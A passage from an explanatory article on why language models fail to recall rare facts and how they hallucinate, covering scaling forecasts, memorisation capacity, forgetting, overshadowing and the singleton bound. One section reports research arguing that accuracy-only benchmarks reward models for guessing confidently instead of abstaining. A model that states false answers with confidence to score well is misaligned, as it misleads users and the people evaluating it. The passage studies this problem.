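Smith and colleagues also counted citations to the papers that each model recalled correctly, which is closer to a count for a single fact. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell in proportion to P^(−0.35), where P is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in model size cut it by a little more than half. If that trend continued, cutting the median tenfold would take a model about 700 times larger. This figure is rough because it depends on which papers the models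 listed, but it shows that the result depends heavily on what researchers count.

The formula also becomes less reliable for the rarest topics and largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Its quality on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, was 0.90, close to the predicted 0.91. On school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, its quality was 0.43, compared with a predicted 0.56. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

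### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

Kandpal and colleagues had reached a far more pessimistic estimate in 2022. For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98), which they extended to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task. They write in the introduction that competitive accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but in a later section they give a figure of more than a quintillion (10¹⁸).

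The large differences between the paper's figures show how fragile the estimate was. When accuracy rises slowly with the logarithm of model size, a small change in the slope or the target accuracy can change the estimated size by a factor of a thousand. The largest BLOOM model was also only about 300 times the size of the smallest, while a quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest. The estimate therefore assumed that the same linear trend would continue far beyond the observed range.

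Mallen and colleagues found similar evidence that larger models are only slightly more accurate on rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 19%. *LMEnt* also found that going from 170 million to one billion parameters improved accuracy on frequent facts but barely improved it on rare ones.

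Recent models do far better on questions about obscure facts than these results suggested. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SimpleQA Verified* that frontier models scored too well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for those tests to distinguish between them. Their benchmark has 1,000 closed-book questions, mostly about niche subjects, such as how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season. According to Google DeepMind (2025), accuracy on this benchmark rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

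By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was answering 79% of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis had already removed questions that had become too easy.

Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but the few known figures are far below a quadrillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion, about 1/330 of that. The newer benchmarks don't include counts of relevant documents, so they can't show how a current model would do on the same questions Kandpal and colleagues used. But the forecast was almost certainly too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

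Data from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) help explain why. Li wrote 1,400 questions and used a series of increasingly capable models to sort them into seven levels of obscurity. Level 3, for example, contains questions that a model with 32 billion parameters could answer and one with 7.6 billion could not. Li then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Overall accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, but the gain varied greatly between levels.

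| Level | First model in the series to answer | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

Part of this pattern comes from Li's use of models' answers to define the levels, but S-shaped curves would also produce it. At each level, accuracy stays low until models reach a certain size, then rises quickly and flattens near the top. Small models have already learned most of level 1, while most open models are still too small for level 6. A straight line fitted to the low, flat part of such a curve will greatly overestimate the size needed to reach the top.

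The error can be large, as the Level 6 results show. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of these questions correctly. (It reached 46.4% when it reasoned first, so it had stored some facts that it could not recall directly.) GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. If accuracy rose from 16.5% by 8 points for each tenfold increase in size, a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to reach 67%. GPT-5.5's size is undisclosed, but Li estimates from its overall score that its factual knowledge is about equal to that of an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

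The BLOOM models may have been on the same flat part of the curve for facts with fewer than 100 documents. Their accuracy closely fit a straight line, but the bottom of an S-curve can look straight over a limited range. Differences in training data between BLOOM and current models may also explain part of the improvement.

Researchers disagree about how much the data matter, apart from model size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at a given size, newer models did not recall significantly more facts than older ones. Improved training methods had made small models much better at reasoning but had not noticeably increased the number of facts they could recall. Li argues that this is because each fact has to take up some space in the parameters, whereas a skill can be stored more efficiently.

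*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a model that recalled many more facts than others of its size. The researchers trained Llama 8B on a further eight trillion tokens, half of them ordinary pretraining text and half rewritten versions of Wikipedia. Its score on SimpleQA, the larger set from which Haas and colleagues drew their questions, rose from 7.3 to 23.5. That was higher than the score of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times its size. On TriviaQA, where the facts are more common, its score rose only from 64.3 to 68.5.

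Many SimpleQA answers come from encyclopedias, so the training data closely resembled the test, and the gain might be smaller for facts that aren't in Wikipedia. The finding is compatible with Li's result, which is an average over models whose developers mostly had other aims. An 8-billion-parameter model could evidently store many more rare facts than it had learned from ordinary web text, and it learned them when the researchers restated those facts many times.

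## How repetition makes a fact stored and retrievable

To find out what repetition does inside a model, researchers invent facts and control how many times the model sees them.

### Storage and exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store after a given number of exposures, or appearances of each fact in training. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date (from 67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2). They then trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on these people's biographies. Because the details are random, a model can't work them out and has to store them. One person's details contain log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2), or 47.6, bits of information.

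A model that knows only the range of possible details has a loss of 47.6 bits on each person, and a model that knows everything has a loss of zero. The amount stored per person is therefore

bits stored = 47.6 − loss in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li added up this information for all the people, including their names, and divided the total by the number of parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they could store about half as much, or 1 bit per parameter. Leaving names aside, a model with 100 million parameters could hold about 4.2 million of these people after 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million after 100.

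These models were trained only on useful biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as it did after the same exposures without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures amid the junk, it stored only about three-quarters as much as after 100 without it. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful text, much like a website's name, cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The effect of a given number of mentions can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the training text and whether good sources are identifiable.

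*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data with no patterns to generalise from. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If such a model doesn't know a fact from an obscure Wikipedia article, too few exposures may be a better explanation than too little space, though information from the rest of the web also takes up space.

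### Gains and losses during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts from one training step to the next. They resumed pretraining partly trained OLMo models and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. They trained some models on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart, others on ten paraphrases, and others on the passage once.

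The probability of the correct phrase jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. If R is the share of the gain that remains, its decline between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak is roughly

R(t₁) − R(t₂) = a log(t₂/t₁)

where a is the rate of forgetting. A model therefore loses about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the models usually forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level.

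The seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the one-billion-parameter model. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that more training text helps mainly because more facts recur often enough to be learned, not because models become better at learning facts.

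Chang and colleagues also propose a learnability threshold. If a fact returns only after the model has lost the whole gain from its last appearance, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This could explain why models do badly on rare facts. But they had to extrapolate to estimate when the gain would reach zero, and there is probably no sharp cut-off. The largest BLOOM model could answer some questions that had only about ten relevant pretraining documents, although it may have guessed some of the answers.

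A newer experiment measured the effect of exposure more precisely, but for whole documents instead of facts. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's original training with some of the text replaced. They made 7,814 matched pairs of documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They then compared the resulting model with the developers' own, which had otherwise seen the same data in the same order.

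One exposure to an arXiv paper made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. Eight exposures raised the probability by 17%, and 32 roughly doubled it. In logarithms, the gain was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures. Some of the gains from early exposures had disappeared by the end of training:

| When the model saw the document | Gain in log probability per token | Share left at the end |
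|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 updates | 0.084 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

Early exposures had a larger effect because the learning rate was higher, but more training followed to overwrite them. Multiplying the two columns gives a final gain of about 0.018 in both cases. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing. With a different learning-rate schedule, the two effects might not cancel out.

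A gain proportional to the number of exposures can be consistent with the finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the document count. A model starts to answer correctly only when the right answer becomes more likely than the alternatives, and some facts probably need far more exposures than others to reach that point. If as many facts need between 10 and 100 exposures as need between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase will add the same number of correct answers. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also found the logarithmic pattern in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, where they controlled the exposures to 2,048 invented facts.

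How much a model forgets also depends on how it is taught later facts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating a single statement, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference.

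### Learning to look facts up

A stored fact about a person is of little use unless the model can retrieve it from the person's name. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on synthetic biographies to study how this ability develops. The model quickly learned which details were common across the population, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn which details belonged to whom. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

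During the plateau, the model was developing attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word influences a prediction. It learned to give more weight to the person's name when predicting a detail about them. When the researchers gave a new model attention patterns from one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

Showing the model some people more often than others also shortened the plateau, probably because the model could learn from the frequent people how to look up names and then apply the same mechanism to everyone else. But the model saw the rare people less often, so it learned their details more slowly once the plateau ended. Frequent facts can therefore help a model learn rare ones, but they can also take up training time that it needs for them.

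### Interference between facts

Later training can overwrite a fact because many facts share the same parameters. Overlapping facts can also interfere with each other, which makes a fact harder to recall. Smith and colleagues use this interference to explain their results on scholarly references. If a model represents each fact as a random direction in a space with N dimensions, the overlap between two facts is typically about 1/√N.

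If a fact's signal grows with its frequency f, the model recalls it when

f^b > 1/√N

where b is a positive number that sets how fast the signal grows. If b is 1, four times as many dimensions halve the frequency that a fact needs. But dimensions grow more slowly than parameters. On one estimate that Smith and colleagues cite, N is proportional to the number of parameters to the power of 0.4, so a model would need 32 times as many parameters to have four times as many dimensions.

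This account motivates the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to their data, but doesn't prove it. The inequality gives a sharp cut-off for each fact, and they chose the logistic function as a convenient way to get a smooth score. They also assume power laws for signal strength, for the number of dimensions, and for the relation between a topic's size and the frequency of its facts, and they can't check these assumptions separately. Also, 1/√N describes a fact's overlap with only one other fact, while the total interference depends on how many other facts are active and how strong they are.

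Forgetting between exposures would also favour frequent facts, so their advantage can't show which explanation is right. A better test would vary only the time between exposures, keeping their number and the other training text the same. The forgetting explanation predicts that spacing will matter, but the interference formula doesn't include spacing.

### When a relation becomes linear

Frequency is also related to how simply a model represents a relation. Merullo and colleagues used the formula o ≈ Ws + b to estimate counts from a model's internal workings, and it fits some relations much better than others. They treat a relation as almost perfectly linear if using the formula changes the model's answer to the intended one more than 90% of the time.

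OLMo-7B consistently reached this level for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations above the threshold were usually linear even early in training, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training. The thresholds may differ because of model size, but three models are too few to tell.

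A formula that works for nearly every subject suggests that the model has learned a general operation, such as going from a country to its largest city. But a model can recall facts without such an operation. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation for 84% of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average and the formula worked for 44% of edits. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how many mentions a single fact needs.

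### Repeating words and repeating facts

A model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored almost as many bits when each person had a single biography, repeated word for word, as when the wording varied. But in their earlier work, models trained on such uniform text could answer almost no questions about it, even after further training in question answering. Models trained on varied biographies could answer them.

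*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a Llama model with one billion parameters. The researchers trained it further for 100 passes over the same documents. The model got better at predicting the text, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. In their broader tests, recall of facts about entities that were frequent in the original training text improved briefly before declining, while recall of facts about rare entities barely improved.

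Repetition in one language may do little for recall in another. Gaber and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on English and Arabic and varied how often each invented fact appeared in each language. An exposure in the other language improved accuracy only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language being tested. In a model with seven billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

Almost nothing transferred between two copies of English when a model was trained on both with separate sets of tokens for the same words. Replacing Arabic words with English equivalents before training raised transfer between English and Arabic to as much as 12.6%.

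These results make it harder to explain how OLMo-7B could have learned facts in other languages mainly from English text. But Gaber and colleagues showed their models each fact at most 1,000 times per language. Most of OLMo's facts were common in English, and transfer may need far more repetition than that.

### Encoding and recall

A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its source, and recalls the fact if it can answer ordinary questions about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured both in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

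To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, usually about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a question. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct.

The test for knowing a fact is stricter. The researchers asked four questions about each fact, two in each direction, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. For each question, they drew eight answers at a temperature of 1 and had another model grade them. A model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each question are correct. They tested recall with and without thinking, which is intermediate text the model writes before it answers. They never allowed thinking in the encoding test, because a model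 might use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

These tests sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without thinking and 11% to 12% with it. Smaller models more often failed to encode facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, but recall failures became a larger share of the remaining errors.

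Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Real results aren't independent, because a model that can answer one wording can usually answer the other. Even on direct questions, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap.

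The passage may also help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate shows that the answers weren't obvious from the passages. But a stronger model could still make better use of the same clues. Testing models on passages about events after their training ended would help check this, because any correct completion would have to be a guess.

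Rarity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the 20% of pages with the most views and 94.5% of facts from the 20% with the fewest. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In frontier models, this gap in recall was often more than 25 percentage points.

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they didn't encode. This supports the view that thinking helps models find stored facts, especially since each question requires only one fact. However, a model that encodes a fact may already be close to passing all four questions, so thinking needs to help less. Thinking helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by about 20 points, compared with 11 for popular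 facts.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle in frontier models, but their evidence covers only facts from Wikipedia. Developers often repeat Wikipedia during training, so even its least-viewed pages may get more exposures than an ordinary web page. Page views are also a rough proxy for frequency in the training text. Li tested more obscure subjects, including computer scientists whose work had 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name such a researcher's field and one real piece of work. Li tested only recall, so models may have encoded some of those facts without being able to recall them, but the Wikipedia results don't show that they did.

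### The same fact in two directions

Recall also depends on which name comes first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions, which follow the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% on reversed ones. With thinking, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing the answer in the less familiar direction.

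He and colleagues found that the order of the names in a question can also affect whether a model recognises a fact. They gave OLMo-2 32B true statements and questions about relations that work both ways, such as marriage. One test paired people whose names appeared at least 100,000 times in the corpus with spouses whose names appeared fewer than 1,000 times. The model accepted 70.9% of the marriages when the question put the more common name first, but 45.0% when it put the rarer name first.

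For siblings, the difference was 11 points when the less frequent name had fewer than 1,000 mentions, but less than one point when it had 10,000 to 100,000. When both names had more than 100,000, order made no significant difference for any of the four relations. He and colleagues didn't count the sentences in each order, but they suggest that writers usually put the famous person first, so models see more sentences in that order.

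The two studies disagree about recognition, possibly because only one used multiple-choice questions, which let a model compare the right answer with wrong ones. He and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about true facts only, so the model may simply have been more likely to say yes when a famous name came first. Whatever the cause, the relevant document count can't predict the difference, because it is the same whichever name comes first.

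## What models say when the true answer is rare

A model that has not stored a rare fact, or can't retrieve it, often answers anyway. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. How often models hallucinate depends partly on how many facts are rare, and the false answers often come from common facts.

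### The singleton bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some of these errors follow from predicting text well, even if the training text has no mistakes. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. It uses singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, to estimate how many facts the text leaves out.

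This works because, if we remove one birthday statement at random, the chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday equals the share of statements that are singletons. The next statement written has about the same chance of being about a person whose birthday is missing from the text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

If 20% of future birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, a model whose probabilities match the text should give about 20% of its probability to statements about those people's birthdays. The training text doesn't show which of these statements are true, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

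Kalai and Vempala considered text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions, and to training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and one way to write it. They also assume that people ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%,

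err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, err is the model's error rate, N is the number of training statements, s is the number of singletons divided by N, and E is the number of wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers with how often those answers occur.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million birthday statements and 20% are singletons. The second term is then about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated base model gives a false date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1% here, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%.

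The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 people have one birthday statement each and 80 famous people have ten each, singletons make up 20% of the 1,000 statements, but 71% of the people appear only once. A test with one question per person would contain a much larger share of rare facts than the bound assumes.

The bound also does not imply that models get singletons wrong, since a model could memorise every singleton and still make all its errors on people missing from the text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that usually appear more than once, such as references to published papers. Models do invent references, so other causes, such as limited capacity, must contribute. Real models also fail to retain many singletons, which can push their error rates well above the bound.

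Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid these errors by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone can't prevent it. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't cover arithmetic or anything else a model can work out.

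In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. The 10,000 training lists each gave an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons (lists that appear only once in the training data) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. This increase is only half as steep as the singleton share alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it from the singleton share.

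Miao and Kearns also trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut one model's false statements by about 40%, because the model concentrated on facts it had learned well. This did not make it better at answering questions about particular people, and its recall would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. This repetition mainly changes which facts a model states unprompted, so it does little to help someone asking about a rare one.

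### Why models guess instead of abstaining

The bound doesn't count "I don't know" as an error, so a model can avoid errors by abstaining. Suppose the model in the birthday example recites every date in its training text and abstains on everyone else. It makes no errors, but it gives no probability to the 20% of new statements that concern people missing from that text. Its miscalibration is therefore 0.2, which cancels the singleton term. Pretraining penalises this miscalibration, though post-training can reward it.

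Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth could give some credit for abstaining.

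They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame accuracy-based tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which appeared in *Nature*. The scoring argument proves that these tests reward guessing, but it can't show how much of models' guessing comes from developers' efforts to score well on them.

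### When a frequent fact supplies the answer

The singleton bound predicts how often a model errs, but not which false answer it gives. Sometimes the model gives the answer to a related fact that appears more often in its training data. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, who co-wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. To measure it, they trained models on groups of statements that shared some wording but had different answers. In one kind of group, several statements were about different events in Dubai and one was about an event in Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" when asked where the Istanbul event took place.

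The researchers divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model correctly gave the frequent answer. This ratio, the relative hallucination rate, rose with the imbalance between the two answers.

| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J-6B, location of an event | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
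| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-160M, random tokens | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to this rate, R:

R = α log(P/P₀)

P is the number of statements with the frequent answer divided by the number with the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants. Formulas of the same form describe the effects of model size and relative length. Relative length is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the words that identify the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one of seven, so the relative length is 7. A model that gives this word too little weight may name Kim Jong Un.

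The researchers fitted the formulas to models trained from scratch on random tokens, then used the formulas to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the true rate, or four percentage points if the true rate was 50%. This is good evidence for the trend within the range they tested, but the error rate can't keep rising with the logarithm of P once it reaches 100%.

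The formula also uses only the ratio of the two counts, although the number of exposures to the rare fact matters too. In the fine-tuning data, a ratio of 2:1 meant two statements of one fact and one of the other. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would replace a fact mentioned 10,000 times with a related fact mentioned a million times.

Evidence that larger models overshadow more is weaker. On random tokens, the average overshadowing rate was 77% for Pythia-160M and 90% for Llama-2-7B, but these models come from different families. Within the Pythia family, the rate barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then rose to 82% at 2.8 billion. After ordinary pretraining, larger models recall more of the rare facts, so any increase in overshadowing doesn't outweigh that gain.

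When the researchers asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's pretraining corpus and none of female ones, though the zero probably means their search missed other wordings. They report only a handful of such prompts, which illustrate the effect but can't show how common it is.

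An overshadowed answer may still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt a second time with the neglected words hidden, then favoured answers that were more likely with those words visible. This raised the accuracy of a Llama-2-7B chat model on questions about the time of an event from 41% to 65%, so overshadowing can be one cause of recall failure.

### Shortcuts as a prior

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe such errors as a competition between two readings of a prompt. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers call "50 metres" and "car wash" keys, meaning features of the prompt that suggest what it is about. Each key brings up a task, which here is a rule for choosing how to travel.

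The model starts with a prior probability for each pair of a key and a task, based on how often they occur in the training text:

π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k)

The first factor is how frequent the key is, and the second is how often the task accompanies it. Hu and colleagues prove that a model will prefer the shortcut answer if the shortcut's pair is sufficiently more frequent than the correct pair. But they assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two readings, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

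Suppose the shortcut is 100 times as frequent as the correct reading. If the prompt favours the correct reading by a factor of 10, the shortcut still leads by 10 to 1, but if the factor is 1,000, the correct reading leads by 10 to 1. Hu and colleagues accept that a model can learn to use such evidence from the prompt if its training text often shows the two keys together.

Researchers tested models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. When the prompt gave only the two names and the description, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%.

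The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. With more thinking, this error rate fell to 2.6%. Many errors therefore came from failing to use facts the model could recall.

The results don't show that frequency caused these failures. Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple bias toward famous names would produce. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the rest. Models may have learned more about famous people, which would make them easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award, but they could not count such links because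 they had no access to the training data.

The researchers found similar errors in 500 everyday problems, such as whether to tow a trailer to its safety inspection or walk there without it. Gemini erred on 3.6% of these and DeepSeek on 36.4%. The prompts stated the deciding constraint, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the errors. But the researchers chose the tempting cues from a database of word associations, so they again did not test the link to training frequency.

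### Familiar conclusions

A familiar claim can also distort a model's judgement of a text in the prompt. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They asked the models whether one statement implied another, after replacing the first with an unrelated statement about the same names. For example, the statement that George Bush resided in Texas doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas.

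The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to accept a false inference if they had separately affirmed its conclusion. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias because they attribute it to the training text attesting, or stating, the conclusion. But they identified these conclusions by asking the models and did not search any training text. The result shows that a model's existing assertions affect its reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of how often a claim must appear in training text to have this effect.

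They tested the effect of frequency more directly by replacing the names in valid inferences with other real names, which left the logic unchanged. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the originals, 66.5% of those with names rare in a news corpus, and 55.3% of those with common names. Common names evidently made the inferences harder for the model to follow.

When the researchers replaced names with placeholders, the models relied more on the frequency of the other words. They were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to accept a false inference if the first statement's wording was rarer in Google's book data than the conclusion's. This shortcut often works because a specific word, such as "sprint", tends to be rarer than the general word it implies, such as "run".

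McKenna and colleagues report the same kinds of errors in GPT-4. The trailer problems suggest that a familiar association can still override the prompt in models from 2026, although choosing an action is a different task from judging an inference.

### False answers that nobody wrote

Models can make all of these errors without the false claim appearing in their training data. The singleton bound assumes error-free training text, and overshadowing can occur even when all training statements are consistent with each other. Deleting documents that state a falsehood might therefore help with a popular misconception, but it would not stop a model from misapplying a true fact. Adding more true documents about the frequent fact could even make overshadowing worse.

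Blind guesses are also easier to notice than borrowed answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so anyone who repeated the question would have had reason to doubt the answers. A model that borrows from a frequent neighbour can give the same wrong answer every time. Hu and colleagues tested error detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers about pairs of scientists. Detectors that relied on uncertainty or disagreement between answers scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that compared the answers with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

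## Which claim wins when training documents contradict each other

Training text contains many falsehoods, often alongside the truth. When documents disagree, frequency matching predicts that a model will give each answer a probability equal to its share of the text. To test this, researchers train models on text in which they control how often each answer appears. They have found that a false answer repeated in the same form gets about the probability its frequency predicts. Errors that all differ get somewhat less than predicted, and that probability is split among them, so the true answer can be the most likely one even when most documents are wrong.

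### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

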